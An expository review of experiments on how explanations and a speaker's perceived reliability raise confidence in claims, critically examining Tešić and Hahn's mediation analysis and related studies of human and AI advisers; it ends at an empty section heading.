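# How explanations and the perceived reliability of their source change confidence in a claim, from human speakers to AI systems

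## Claims, explanations and sources: what the studies measure

People often accept claims on someone else's word. A woman who has coughed for six weeks may hear that she has asthma from her doctor, a stranger in the waiting room or an AI system on her phone. Any of them may also explain that in asthma the airways narrow in response to cold air, which causes coughing at night and in winter. Such an explanation tends to make people more confident in the diagnosis and improve their opinion of the speaker. *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (Tešić and Hahn, 2023) reports experiments with short written dialogues in which an explanation increased confidence more when the speaker was a novice than when the speaker was an expert.

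Psychologists who study explanation had mostly ignored the speaker. They asked how people's judgment of an explanation depends on its simplicity, the number of facts it covers and its fit with what they already know. Researchers who study persuasion and testimony had long considered the speaker as well. Aristotle discussed the speaker's authority and credibility as a means of persuasion, according to the historical sketch in *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion*, and in modern social psychology the Yale group studied the expertise and trustworthiness of people who deliver messages. Later models of persuasion described two ways people change their minds, one through the content of the arguments and one through cues such as the speaker's standing. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) argue in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* that the two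 are more closely connected, because a speaker's reliability affects how much weight a message carries and the message in turn affects how reliable the speaker seems. For example, someone who claims that the Earth is flat will seem less credible the next time he speaks.

Arguments and explanations both raise confidence in a claim. Hahn and Tešić (2023), in *Argument and Explanation*, therefore find it surprising that so few researchers had studied the reliability of the speaker giving an explanation. They see the same gap in AI research, even though developers of "explainable" systems had already made trust a central goal.

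### Claim, explanation and evidence

A *claim* is a statement whose truth is in question, such as a diagnosis or a chatbot's answer. An *explanation* is an account of how or why the claim would be true. *Evidence* is data that bear on whether the claim is true.

An example from the psychologists Sarah Brem and Lance Rips, which Tešić and Hahn retell, contains data, a claim and an explanation. The data are that welfare recipients have difficulty getting off public aid, and the claim is that a lack of job skills causes this difficulty. The explanation is that job skills raise a person's chances of landing a well-paid job, which brings in enough money to give up welfare checks. Somebody who hears this learns how a lack of skills could keep a person on aid, but not whether it does. Poor health or expensive child care could produce the same difficulty. Telling these causes apart would require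 more data, such as a comparison of recipients who had job training with recipients who did not.

People often miss the difference between explaining a claim and giving evidence for it. Brem and Rips (1995), in *Explanation and Evidence in Informal Reasoning*, started from interviews in which the psychologist Deanna Kuhn had asked people why children fail in school and how they would prove their answer. Many offered a plausible story about uninterested parents. A comparison of children with involved and uninvolved parents would have been evidence. Part of the trouble was a lack of facts. Brem and Rips asked ten people for the evidence they would actually give on such questions and another ten for the best evidence they could imagine. Among answers that were either explanations or genuine evidence, the share of genuine evidence was 34.8% in the first group and 57.6% in the second. But when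 24 students rated ready-made pieces of support, one for each question, on a scale up to 7, they gave causal stories an average of 4.13 and genuine evidence 3.86. That difference is too weak to show that they preferred stories, but they did not rate the evidence higher even though some of it came from studies with random assignment. Brem and Rips conclude that people overrate explanations when they know little about the subject or cannot think of a rival hypothesis.

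Believing a claim more after hearing an explanation can be reasonable. A claim for which nobody can think of a mechanism deserves some suspicion, and a workable mechanism removes some of it. Brem and Rips suggest that relying on explanations might be a valuable rule of thumb for people who know little.

Explanations and arguments are also hard to tell apart in ordinary speech. *Argument-Explanation Complementarity* gives the example "The dog's leg is broken. It was hit by a car." The second sentence gives the cause to a listener who already accepts that the leg is broken, and a reason to believe it to a listener who doubts it. Recipients in the experiments mostly don't know for certain whether the claim is true, so an explanation can work partly as an argument for them too.

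### The source and its reliability

Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, define an explanation as a communicative act in which an explainer conveys information to an audience so that the audience gains some relevant understanding. They add that people can use explanations for other purposes, such as misleading an audience into trusting the explainer, much as a liar exploits the general assumption that speakers aim to tell the truth.

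The *source* is the person or system that makes the claim and gives the explanation. Links and documents that an AI answer points to are *cited references*, not sources. A recipient's *confidence* is how likely she thinks the claim is to be true. Tešić and Hahn measured confidence with a slider from 0% to 100%, and used a second slider to ask how reliable the speaker was as a source of information on the topic.

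That second slider measures *perceived reliability*, how dependable recipients judge the source to be after reading its words. *Stated reliability* is what the experimenter tells them about the source, for example that Dave, who has a theory about the end of the Black Death, is a senior researcher at an institute for global health, or that he is a high school student. For an AI system, it might be a figure for past accuracy. Tešić and Hahn make much the same distinction between external expertise, which rests on qualifications and track record, and perceived expertise, which rests on the impression a speaker makes. For example, jurors who know nothing about ballistics can still notice that a witness contradicts herself. The experimenter controls stated reliability directly but can influence perceived reliability only indirectly, and a fluent or clumsy explanation may shift it away from what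 the initial description suggested.

Reliability has two parts, competence and honesty. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *The appeal to expert opinion*, name expertise and trustworthiness as central when someone cites an expert. *Whom to Believe?* treats the two as independent, because a source that usually tells the truth may still lack the necessary knowledge. Sperber et al. (2010) worry more about honesty, because a speaker's interests rarely match the listener's exactly.

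A single slider for reliability cannot separate competence from honesty. A recipient who moves it from 50 to 65 after an explanation may have concluded that Dave knows his history, or that he is honest because he volunteered his reasons. Tešić and Hahn's novices and experts differ in training and experience, and nothing in their descriptions suggests that any of them would lie, so the result is mainly about competence. Other experiments mix competence and honesty. In one scenario used by Collins and colleagues, either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict recommends valium for a severe cough, and a reader could doubt the addict's knowledge, his motives or both.

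### Mediation, moderation and the gain from explanation

The finding about novices and experts involves both *mediation* and *moderation*. Mediation means that one variable affects another by changing a third, as when an explanation raises trust in the speaker and that trust raises belief in the claim. Moderation, also called interaction, means that the size of an effect depends on another variable, as when an explanation has a larger effect for one kind of speaker than for another. The invented numbers below show both.

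| Speaker | Perceived reliability, no explanation | Perceived reliability, with explanation | Confidence, no explanation | Confidence, with explanation | Gain from explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 40% | 55% | 45% | 60% | 15 points |
| Expert | 70% | 75% | 75% | 80% | 5 points |

The last column shows the moderation, with the novice gaining 15 points and the expert 5. The table also shows the pattern that full mediation would produce. Confidence is exactly 5 points higher than perceived reliability in all four cases, so anyone who knew how reliable recipients judged the speaker to be could predict their confidence without knowing whether they had read an explanation.

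Whether an explanation works through trust in the speaker and whether it helps a novice more than an expert are separate questions. If the explanation raised perceived reliability by 10 points for both speakers, and confidence rose by 10 points as a result, the effect would run through trust but be the same size for both. If perceived reliability instead stayed at 40% for the novice and 70% for the expert, while confidence still rose by 15 points for the novice and 5 for the expert, the explanation would help the novice more without changing trust in either speaker.

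The moderator and the mediator are easy to confuse here because both are called "reliability". The moderator is stated reliability, which the experimenter sets in the description of the speaker, and the mediator is perceived reliability, which the recipient reports at the end. Tešić and Hahn conflate the two when they infer from the smaller gain for experts that reliability mediates more of the effect when it is high. The smaller gain shows only that the effect is smaller. Finding out how much of it perceived reliability mediates would take a separate mediation analysis for novices and for experts.

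Averages like these also don't establish whether trust in the speaker leads to belief in the claim or the other way around. Recipients may think better of the speaker because the explanation made the claim more plausible to them.

The *gain from explanation* is confidence with the explanation minus confidence without it, for the same claim and the same source. Recipients in the table believe the expert more than the novice throughout. They believe even the expert's bare assertion (75%) more than the novice's explained one (60%), although the gain from explanation is three times as large for the novice. Whether experts or novices explain more persuasively therefore depends on whether "persuasively" refers to final confidence or to the gain.

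The same change in percentage points can also mean a larger or smaller change in odds, depending on the starting point. The *odds* of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A move from 45% to 50% raises the odds from about 0.8 to 1, while a move from 90% to 95% raises them from 9 to 19. A recipient who starts at 90% can rise by at most ten points. In the invented table, the explanation has a larger effect on the novice by either measure, multiplying the odds by about 1.8 for the novice and 1.3 for the expert. In real data, however, a difference in points could shrink or even reverse when recalculated in odds.

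### When the source is an AI system

A doctor explains a diagnosis in words, but the explanations AI systems give take a wider range of forms. Some methods highlight the parts of the input that most influenced a prediction, such as a patient's age or regions of an image. Others show similar past cases, or state what would have needed to differ for the output to change. Language models can write a rationale in prose, and some display reasoning before they answer.

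AI explanations do not all explain the same thing. A written rationale for a diagnosis usually gives reasons why the patient would have the disease, as a doctor's explanation does, and it comes closest to what Tešić and Hahn's speakers provide. A map of highlighted pixels explains the system instead, by showing what drove its output. Users may want neither kind of explanation. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital tool for detecting sepsis. The clinicians had little interest in the cause of the sepsis, since the treatment would be the same regardless. They wanted to know what data the model used and how it had performed in validation, which is information about its stated reliability.

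Studies of AI advice often measure what people do with the advice as well as what they believe. *Over-reliance* means accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting correct advice. When these studies measure confidence, they frequently measure how sure people are of their own decision. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants decided first without help, then with an AI prediction, then with an explanation as well. Their mean confidence changed little with the prediction (from 3.66 to 3.61) and rose to 3.81 with the explanation, which did not improve accuracy further. In the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations made no detectable difference to people's confidence in their decisions, which averaged between 5.6 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale with or without them.

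Neither set of figures measures confidence in the claim. A person who overrules the AI system can be very sure of her decision because she thinks the system's claim is false. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point in participants' confidence before they saw the AI prediction was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a recommendation that conflicted with their own answer. Whether such a refusal is under-reliance or good judgement depends on whether the recommendation was correct.

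## How an explanation raises belief in the claim and in the speaker

In many of the early experiments on explanation and belief, participants had to think up the explanation themselves, so there was no speaker to judge. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) asked people to explain a relationship, such as why risk-takers make better firefighters. According to Tešić and Hahn's summary of this literature, those people judged the relationship to be stronger than a control group did. Anderson and Sechler (1986) found a similar rise when they compared people's estimates with and without explaining. Koehler (1991) reported that people were more confident that an event would occur if they had explained why it would. Pennington and Hastie (1993) found that a better story connecting the evidence made jurors more confident in their decision.

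Explaining may have this effect because it makes the claim easier to imagine. Someone who works out that a risk-taker would hesitate less at the door of a burning house can picture the relationship she had only been told about. Explaining may also narrow her attention to one hypothesis, so that she thinks of bold firefighters who save people and overlooks those who get themselves killed. Both processes could happen at once, but overlooking the alternatives is not a good reason to be confident.

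### Reading an explanation

People who read an explanation might respond differently from people who invent one, because they put in less thought and may be warier of a stranger's reasoning than of their own. Tešić and Hahn therefore first tested whether the effect also holds for readers. In Experiment 1, they recruited 130 native English speakers through the online research platform Prolific and gave each of them five short texts. The topics were the end of the Black Death, China's population growth despite the one-child policy, how medical staff catch Ebola, Switzerland's armed neutrality in the Second World War, and how vaccines build immunity. Everyone read the five claims, and 64 people also read an explanation of each.

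The Black Death text begins with the millions of deaths in the 14th century and the question of how the plague ended. Both versions then present a popular belief that the plague subsided mostly because of quarantines. The longer version adds that people kept away from the sick and from rats and fleas, that the healthy left home only when they had to, and that those who could afford it fled to the country. Readers of either version then used a slider to rate their confidence that quarantines had ended the plague.

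Average confidence across the five texts was 58.9% without explanations and 70.0% with them. The explanation group was more confident on every text, so no single topic produced the result. Other people had rated the explanations highly in an earlier study by Zemla and colleagues, with average quality ratings between 5.1 and 6.4 out of 7. Zemla and colleagues had collected them from sites such as Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five".

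However, the study used only five texts, and its statistical analysis accounts for differences between people but not between texts. The results are therefore better evidence of how other people would respond to these five explanations than of how people would respond to other explanations. The Black Death passage also tells readers that medieval people isolated themselves. Readers who didn't know this could reasonably count it as evidence for the claim, so some of the 11-point gain may come from new facts rather than from the mechanism.

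### Right and wrong answers

Experiment 1 leaves open whether explanations make people more accurate, since nobody scored the claims as true or false. *Explanations* (Graeber, Roth and Schesch, 2024) used 15 questions about money, each with a correct or generally agreed answer. Two of the questions were whether savings that earn 2.5% interest will buy more or less after a year of 3% inflation, and whether actively managed funds beat passive funds after fees.

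In the first stage, 466 people answered the questions and recorded a spoken explanation for each answer, with a median length of 26 seconds. Speakers could earn a bonus if a listener then answered correctly, and listeners knew this, so they had little reason to suspect that speakers were misleading them. In the second stage, 1,103 other people answered the same questions, learned a speaker's answer, and then answered again. For about four in five questions, they also heard the speaker's explanation.

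Listeners who learned only the speaker's answer improved from 55.4% correct to 59.5%, while those who also heard the explanation improved from 55.2% to 62.7%. The extra improvement came entirely from listeners who had been wrong and met a speaker who was right. Of these, 42.8% switched to the correct answer when they learned only the speaker's answer, and 55.8% switched when they also heard the explanation. When the listener had been right and the speaker was wrong, 23.1% switched to the wrong answer without an explanation and 22.9% with one, so on average hearing the reasoning behind a wrong answer did not help listeners reject it.

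The content of the explanations accounts for much of this asymmetry. When a correct speaker faced a mistaken listener, 55.8% of explanations contained a sound argument, compared with 4.7% when a mistaken speaker faced a correct listener. About half of the explanations in the second group contained a fallacious argument. Graeber and colleagues estimate that argument quality explains at most a quarter of the asymmetry. They attribute around 60% to richness, meaning how detailed, well organised and fitted to the question an explanation is. GPT-4, a language model, scored the transcripts for richness. The researchers did not assign speakers to give rich or sparse explanations, so the effect attributed to richness may partly come from something else, such as how well the speaker understood the question.

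Some wrong explanations were more persuasive than the average for wrong answers suggests. Over half of the speakers who wrongly favoured active funds argued that such funds can react quickly to changes in the market. When listeners had been right, hearing this argument raised the rate of switching to the wrong answer by more than 20 percentage points compared with learning the speaker's answer alone. Graeber and colleagues also note that conspiracy theories can be very rich, and warn that richness may go with truth in their study only because the speakers wanted listeners to be right.

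When Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2026) revised *Explanations*, they changed the abstract's description of how much explanations improve overall accuracy from "strongly" in 2024 to "somewhat" in 2026. Both abstracts report the difference between true and false answers.

Some listeners saw the speaker's answer with a number for how confident the speaker was. Adding the number made no significant difference to how often they switched, so an explanation does more than signal that the speaker feels sure. Others read a transcript of the explanation instead of hearing the recording. When they were wrong and the speaker was right, they switched 8.1 percentage points more often than people who had only the answer. That is 62% of the effect of the spoken version, so written explanations, the form Tešić and Hahn used throughout, keep most of the benefit.

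Graeber and colleagues argue that an explanation can have this effect only by changing how confident the listener is that the speaker's answer is correct. The listener may find the answer itself more plausible or the speaker more competent, and the rate of switching cannot distinguish between the two.

### The effect on the speaker

For Experiment 2, Tešić and Hahn rewrote the five texts as dialogues so they could also ask about the speaker. In one, Dave and Jimmy belong to a research group on historical pandemics, and Dave says he thinks the Black Death subsided mostly because of quarantines. Depending on the version, the dialogue either ends there or continues with Jimmy asking "How so?" and Dave giving the explanation. Participants then rated their confidence in the claim and Dave's reliability.

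Of the 52 people who took part, 28 received explanations. Confidence averaged 51.0% without an explanation and 61.7% with one, while perceived reliability averaged 45.0% without and 58.4% with. With so few people, the estimates of both gains are imprecise. The reported test statistics imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 3 to 18 points for the gain in confidence and 4 to 22 for the gain in reliability.

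In the dialogue without an explanation, nobody questions Dave's claim, so he isn't refusing to explain it. Participants who think better of him in the longer version may be impressed by his knowledge of the plague, or simply because he had an answer ready when Jimmy asked. The experiment cannot distinguish these, but either would be a reason to trust him more.

Ratings on the two sliders were closely correlated (0.7), which raised the possibility that bored participants might have set the first slider with some care and then dragged the second to about the same place. If the explanation affected only confidence, this copying would create an apparent effect on reliability, and vice versa.

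Experiment 3 was designed to rule this out by asking each person only one of the two questions, so nobody had another rating to copy. Of 121 new participants, 60 rated their confidence and 61 rated the speaker's reliability, and about half of each group read explanations. Both effects appeared again, with explanations raising confidence from 53.8% to 69.6% and perceived reliability from 52.5% to 62.7%.

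| Experiment | Measure | People | Without explanation | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confidence | 130 | 58.9% | 70.0% | 11.1 points |
| 2 | Confidence | 52 | 51.0% | 61.7% | 10.7 points |
| 2 | Perceived reliability | 52 | 45.0% | 58.4% | 13.4 points |
| 3 | Confidence | 60 | 53.8% | 69.6% | 15.8 points |
| 3 | Perceived reliability | 61 | 52.5% | 62.7% | 10.2 points |

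These results are strong evidence that good explanations raise both ratings for these five topics, but it is much less certain whether one rise causes the other.

### The mediation analysis

Tešić and Hahn used the data from Experiment 2 to argue that the explanation raises confidence mainly by raising the speaker's perceived reliability. They followed a standard procedure by Baron and Kenny (1986), which compares three regressions. Let E be 1 for people who read explanations and 0 for people who did not:

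- confidence = constant + c × E
- reliability = constant + a × E
- confidence = constant + c′ × E + b × reliability

The coefficient c is the total effect of the explanation on confidence, which was 10.7 points. The coefficient a is its effect on perceived reliability, 13.4 points. In the third regression, c′ is the difference that remains between people who read an explanation and people who did not when they find the speaker equally reliable. In a simple linear model the total effect splits into two parts:

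c = c′ + a × b

The product a × b is the indirect effect, the amount by which the explanation raises belief in the claim by making the speaker seem more reliable. If the explanation raised belief only in this way, c′ would be zero.

In Experiment 2, the direct effect of an explanation on confidence (c′) was close to zero (p = .69), while perceived reliability strongly predicted confidence. The indirect effect was around 90% of the total, so about 9.6 of the 10.7 points would come through perceived reliability. These figures also imply that b was about 0.7, meaning that participants who rated the speaker 10 points more reliable were about 7 points more confident in the claim.

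The small sample is reason enough to be cautious about the 90%. The direct effect did not differ significantly from zero, but calculations from the reported figures show that the data are compatible with an effect of five points or more, about half of the total. The 260 pairs of ratings came from only 52 people, each of whom read either five explanations or none.

A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but not causal. Tešić and Hahn assigned explanations at random but only measured perceived reliability, so anything that raises or lowers both ratings together will inflate b. For example, some people tend to give high ratings, and others already believe the claim and so think well of the person who makes it. The two ratings were also closely related among people who read no explanation, so much of the relationship must have causes other than the explanation.

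Tešić and Hahn take Experiment 3 as further support for mediation. It supports the values of c and a, but it provides no new estimate of b because no participant gave both ratings. It also casts some doubt on the 90% figure. If the slope of 0.7 from Experiment 2 held here, a 10.2-point rise in reliability would produce only about 7 points of extra confidence, less than half of the 15.8 observed. The estimates are too imprecise for a firm conclusion, but they hardly suggest that nearly all of the effect comes from the speaker seeming more reliable.

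Experiment 1 gives another reason to doubt that thinking better of Dave accounted for nine tenths of the gain. If it did, one would expect a much smaller gain in Experiment 1, where the texts presented a popular belief and had no Dave. Yet confidence rose by 11.1 points, almost exactly as much as in Experiment 2. Readers may have credited the unnamed writer of the text, though, and the two experiments used different people. A better test would separate the explanation from the speaker, for example by having Dave make the claim and someone else explain it. If confidence in the claim rose just as much while Dave's rating stayed the same, that would show that an explanation can raise belief in a claim without improving readers' opinion of the person who made it.

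Later experiments in the same paper varied the speaker's qualifications and found that people believed experts more. This shows that a speaker's reliability can affect belief, but not how much of an explanation's effect comes from making the speaker seem more reliable.

### From the claim back to the speaker

Belief in the claim may also raise the rating of the speaker, since a reader who thinks Dave is right has a reason to find him reliable. Baron and Kenny's procedure could give the same three results in this case, because the researcher chooses the order of the variables and the procedure cannot test it.

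Collins and colleagues tested whether a claim can change people's opinion of the speaker. In Experiment 1b, 131 people read a description of a speaker, rated his reliability from 0 to 10, read a claim he made and rated him again. Some claims were expected, such as the advice to drink plenty of fluids for a severe cough, and others were unexpected, such as the advice to take valium. Expected claims raised the speaker's rating by 0.45 points on average, and unexpected ones lowered it by 1.12. The speakers offered no explanations and nobody told participants whether the claims were true, so the apparent plausibility of a claim was enough to change their opinion of the speaker.

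A replication with 79 people, Experiment 2b, confirmed only half of this. Expected claims again raised the rating, by 0.51 points. Unexpected claims lowered it by an estimated 0.2 points, too imprecise an estimate for Collins and colleagues to tell whether there was an effect. The unexpected claims may have surprised the second sample less. In the companion experiments, where people rated the claims before learning who made them, these claims averaged 2.96 out of 10 in the first sample and 4.31 in the second.

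Experiment 3 never mentioned reliability, because asking people to rate a speaker twice invites them to change their answer. Some of its 416 participants imagined overhearing a speaker make an expected claim, others imagined an unexpected one, and the rest read no first claim. Later the speaker told all of them something neutral, such as that a new medicine called Fluentem can prevent heart attacks and strokes, and they rated how convincing this was. Ratings of the neutral claim were 0.64 points higher on the 10-point scale after an expected first claim than after an unexpected one. People had apparently judged the speaker by his first claim without being asked to, and applied that judgement to his next one. Neither group differed clearly enough from participants who had read no first claim to show whether the expected claim had raised the ratings or the unexpected one had lowered them.

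A rise of about half a point out of 10 is equivalent to 5 points on a percentage slider, while the explanation in Experiment 2 raised perceived reliability by 13 points. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different claims and speakers. But a more plausible claim might account for part of the speaker's better rating, and the knowledge he showed in explaining it might account for the rest. For the mediation analysis, influence in both directions fits the evidence better than a single path from explanation to speaker to claim.

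A speaker's commitment could also affect both ratings. In *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability*, Mahr and Csibra (2021) showed people statements such as "I saw that..." and "Somebody told me that..." and asked how much they believed each one and how responsible the speaker would be if it proved false. The more people believed a statement, the more accountable they held its speaker, and a claim to have seen something oneself raised both. Speakers who explain a claim may likewise seem more committed to it than those who only assert it, because they give others more to check. Commitment probably doesn't account for the whole effect, though, because the speakers' stated confidence mattered little to Graeber and colleagues' listeners.

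### Reliability without trust

So far "trust in the speaker" has meant a rating of reliability. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) measured trust and reliability separately and found that reliability ratings could rise without trust rising too. They tested six versions of an AI system that advised on meals for people with diabetes, assigning 18 of their 108 participants to each. Participants answered 20 questions, each time first alone, then with the AI system's suggestion, and then with additional help that depended on the version. One version highlighted and labelled the parts of the image behind its suggestion. Its users' average reliability rating rose from 5.28 before the experiment to 6.00 afterwards, while their trust rating went from 5.33 to 5.06, a change small enough to be due to chance. The pattern was the same for written explanations, with reliability rising from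 4.72 to 5.56 and trust slipping from 5.17 to 4.89.

A person can think a system is usually right and still not want to depend on it when choosing food to manage her blood sugar. The result therefore suggests that Dave's higher reliability rating may not mean people are more willing to act on what he says.

This is weaker evidence that the explanations caused the rise in perceived reliability. Participants gave the second rating after working through 20 questions with the system, and experience alone could have improved their opinion. In a version that displayed the system's confidence without explaining its suggestions, the reliability rating rose from 5.00 to 5.72, as much as with the highlighted images, but ratings in that version varied too much for the change to be statistically significant. Average trust fell in all six versions. Chen and colleagues suggest that participants may have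 used the help to improve their own reasoning, and so felt less need to rely on the system.

### Prior knowledge

Explanations add less when people already know the subject. This effect appeared with the vaccination text in all three central comparisons of the first experiments, to differing degrees. It was clearest in Experiment 3, where participants rated the speaker as less reliable on average with the explanation than without it. When participants wrote down their reasons, 11 of 30 in the group without an explanation said that the claim matched what they already knew about vaccines, and they rated the speaker's reliability at 86% on average. In the group with an explanation, only 6 of 31 said so, and their average rating was 84.3%.

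That imbalance alone could reverse the result. If everyone else in both groups had rated the speaker at 60%, the averages would have been about 70% without the explanation and 65% with it, even though the explanation had done no harm. The groups may have differed by chance, or people who had read an explanation may have cited it as their reason without mentioning their own knowledge.

An explanation can raise confidence less among people who already know the subject. People who know how vaccines work learn little from a simple account of it, and they may not feel that the claim needs explaining. They are also confident from the start, so their confidence has less room to rise. An explanation that doubles the odds of a claim moves someone from 50% to 67%, but moves someone who starts at 90% only to about 95%. A smaller gain in points therefore doesn't mean that knowledgeable people ignore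 explanations. Trust in the speaker may also have less room to rise, because people who agree with a speaker before hearing the explanation already have a reason to think the speaker reliable.

Other research fits this account. Koslowski (1996) found that describing a mechanism made more difference for causes that people considered implausible than for plausible ones. Work by Anderson and Sechler and by Koehler also suggests that explanations rarely change the minds of people who already hold a strong opinion. Tešić and Hahn saw clear effects for the one-child policy and Swiss neutrality, two topics that participants did not report knowing about. However, they inferred prior knowledge from written comments rather than measuring it. Familiar topics probably lowered their average gains, so the same explanations might have a larger effect on readers new to all five topics.

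Graeber and colleagues asked listeners to give an answer and rate their certainty before hearing from anyone else. Explanations helped true answers spread more than false ones, both among listeners who had been sure of their first answer and among those who had not. Some of the listeners who had been sure were wrong, so their certainty should not be taken as a measure of knowledge.

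## Experiments that varied who was speaking

The speakers in Experiment 2 differed in how much they were likely to know. A medical practitioner explained how medical staff catch Ebola, while students working on a project explained vaccines and Swiss neutrality. Tešić and Hahn noticed that explanations seemed to improve readers' opinion of the students more than of the better-qualified speakers. But the topics also differed, so the speakers' qualifications might not have caused this. They therefore wrote an expert version and a novice version of every dialogue for Experiments 4 and 5.

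### The same words from different speakers

The experiment has four groups of participants, one for each combination of speaker (novice or expert) and ending (with or without an explanation). In the novice version of the Black Death dialogue, Dave and Jimmy are high school students assigned to find out as much as they can about the plague. In the expert version, they are senior researchers at a well-established institute for global health, planning a project on pandemics. The rest of the wording is the same in both versions. As in Experiment 2, Dave either stops at his claim or explains it when Jimmy asks "How so?"

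The other four topics have similar pairs of speakers. The speaker on vaccines is either an immunologist or a subway operator, and the speaker on the one-child policy is either a policy-maker who specialises in East Asia or someone who has just started a philosophy degree. The speaker on Ebola is either a doctor treating epidemics in West Africa or a person without medical training who read about infected doctors in the news. The speakers on Swiss neutrality are either history professors with a research grant or a high school student.

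Each participant read all five dialogues in one version, then rated the speaker's reliability and their own confidence in the claim. Nobody saw both a novice and an expert, so the results don't depend on a direct comparison. Both speakers use the same sentences, so the results also can't depend on experts explaining things better. Outside the laboratory, an immunologist and a subway operator are unlikely to talk alike, and the difference may matter. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people, in which jargon could make an explanation more satisfying while making it harder to understand. Keeping the wording identical separates the effect of the speaker's description from effects like this.

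### Experiment 4

Experiment 4 had 161 participants, about 40 in each group. People were more confident in a claim when the speaker was an expert. An explanation raised their confidence by 12 points when the speaker was a novice and by 6 when the speaker was an expert.

| Experiment | Speaker | Confidence without explanation | Confidence with explanation | Gain | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
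| 4 (161 people) | Novice | 48.5% | 60.5% | 12.0 points | 1.63 |
| 4 (161 people) | Expert | 67.3% | 73.3% | 6.0 points | 1.33 |
| 5 (959 people) | Novice | 49.0% | 60.25% | 11.25 points | 1.58 |
| 5 (959 people) | Expert | 64.8% | 70.0% | 5.2 points | 1.27 |

The 6-point difference between the two gains (the interaction) was not statistically significant (p = .28). The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 17 points. Experiment 4 is therefore compatible with an explanation helping novices far more than experts, or helping experts slightly more.

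An interaction is harder to detect than a simple effect because it is a difference between two differences. The gain for novices involves two group averages, each subject to chance, while the interaction involves four, which doubles the variance. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives the interaction twice the standard error of the main effect, which here is the gain averaged over novices and experts.

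Tešić and Hahn took their new sample size from a 2014 post by the psychologist Uri Simonsohn on the blog Data Colada. Suppose that n people per group are enough to detect the gain for novices, and that the gain for experts is smaller by a fraction r. To detect the interaction equally well, a study needs about

2n / r²

people per group. If the explanation did nothing at all for experts, r would be 1 and each group would have to double. There are also four groups instead of two, so a study of 100 people becomes a study of 400. With r = 0.7, each group must be about four times as large. Tešić and Hahn used this last multiple, started from the 60 or so people per group in Experiment 1, and aimed for 240 per group.

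They justified an r of 0.7 by arguing that perceived reliability probably mediates a large part of the explanation's effect. This was a mistake, because r measures how much smaller the effect is for experts, not how much of it is mediated. Experiment 4 suggested an r of about 0.5, which calls for groups eight times as large. The mistake did little harm, because Experiment 1 had more people than it needed to detect an effect of the size it found. Judging by the precision of the results, Experiment 5 had a better than 80% chance of detecting a 6-point interaction, while Experiment 4 had about a 20% chance.

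### Experiment 5

Experiment 5 repeated Experiment 4 with 959 new participants and the same dialogues. Confidence in novices' claims rose from 49% to 60.25% with an explanation, and confidence in experts' claims from 64.8% to 70%. This time the interaction was significant (p = .003). Explanations raised confidence about 6 points more for novices than for experts (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 10). The two experiments gave very similar estimates of this difference, and differed only in precision.

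The agreement is more impressive because the first four experiments took place in the summer of 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic gave most people reason to think about quarantines and vaccines, and the fifth took place in January 2023.

Confidence in the novice's claim with an explanation (60.25%) was still 4.5 points below confidence in the expert's claim without one (64.8%). Tešić and Hahn write that a non-expert with a good explanation can, in certain cases, have a similar impact to an expert without one. When neither speaker gave an explanation, the gap was 15.8 points, and on average the novice's explanation closed about 70% of it. When both gave explanations, the gap was 9.75 points.

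Nobody rated the claims before hearing them from a speaker, so the experiments cannot show how much a bare assertion changed people's confidence. An expert's bare assertion may already have given people much of the confidence that an explanation adds for a novice. Readers may assume that a senior researcher could explain his claim if asked, whereas a student has to show that he can.

Earlier work on arguments gave reason to expect the opposite result. Tešić and Hahn borrowed their dialogue format from *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009), which used similar dialogues to study arguments. Hahn, Harris and Corner proposed that a given piece of evidence should change belief more when it comes from a more reliable speaker, and they reported that two experiments confirmed this multiplicative relationship. If explanations worked the same way, the senior researcher's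 explanation should have raised confidence more than the student's. The student's may have raised it more because listeners have to take a report of evidence on trust, but can partly judge for themselves whether avoiding infected people would slow a plague.

### Does the percentage scale produce the result?

The difference between the gains of 11 and 5 points might come more from the slider than from the speakers, because confidence in the expert's claim starts higher and has less room to rise. Garcia Marques and Brauer (2014) discuss a general version of this problem, in which an experiment affects an unmeasured variable and the measured outcome is a nonlinear function of that variable. For example, an explanation could strengthen people's conviction equally for both speakers, and the gains could differ only because people are more reluctant to use the top of the slider.

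Converting the averages to odds gives a first check on whether the percentage scale explains the interaction. In Experiment 5, the explanation raised the odds for the novice's claim from 0.96 (49 to 51) to 1.52, a factor of about 1.58. It raised the odds for the expert's claim from 1.84 to 2.33, a factor of about 1.27, so it still had a larger effect for the novice. If it had multiplied the expert's odds by 1.58 too, confidence in the expert's claim would have risen from 64.8% to about 74.4%, a gain of 9.6 points instead of the observed 5.2. By this estimate, the scale accounts for less than 2 of the 6 points of interaction.

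This check is rough because it uses four averages, and the odds of an average are not the average of people's odds. If one person answers 50% and another 90%, their average of 70% corresponds to odds of 2.3, but their individual odds are 1 and 9, which average 5. Some participants in the expert groups were probably close to 100% before any explanation, particularly on vaccines, so their ratings had little room to rise. A proper test would convert each person's ratings to odds or use a statistical model designed for bounded scales.

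Odds are also only one possible scale. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) treat the choice of measurement scale as a central difficulty in interpreting interactions, and that difficulty applies here. The novice's confidence moves between 49% and 60.25% and the expert's between 64.8% and 70%. Because these ranges do not overlap, stretching the upper part of the scale far enough would make the two gains equal. Each point in the expert's range would have to count for about 2.2 times as much as a point in the novice's range. On a log-odds scale, the usual choice for multiplicative changes, it counts for only about 1.1 times as much. The slider alone could create the interaction only if readers were very reluctant to go above 65%, and nothing in the results suggests that they were.

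### What happened to perceived reliability

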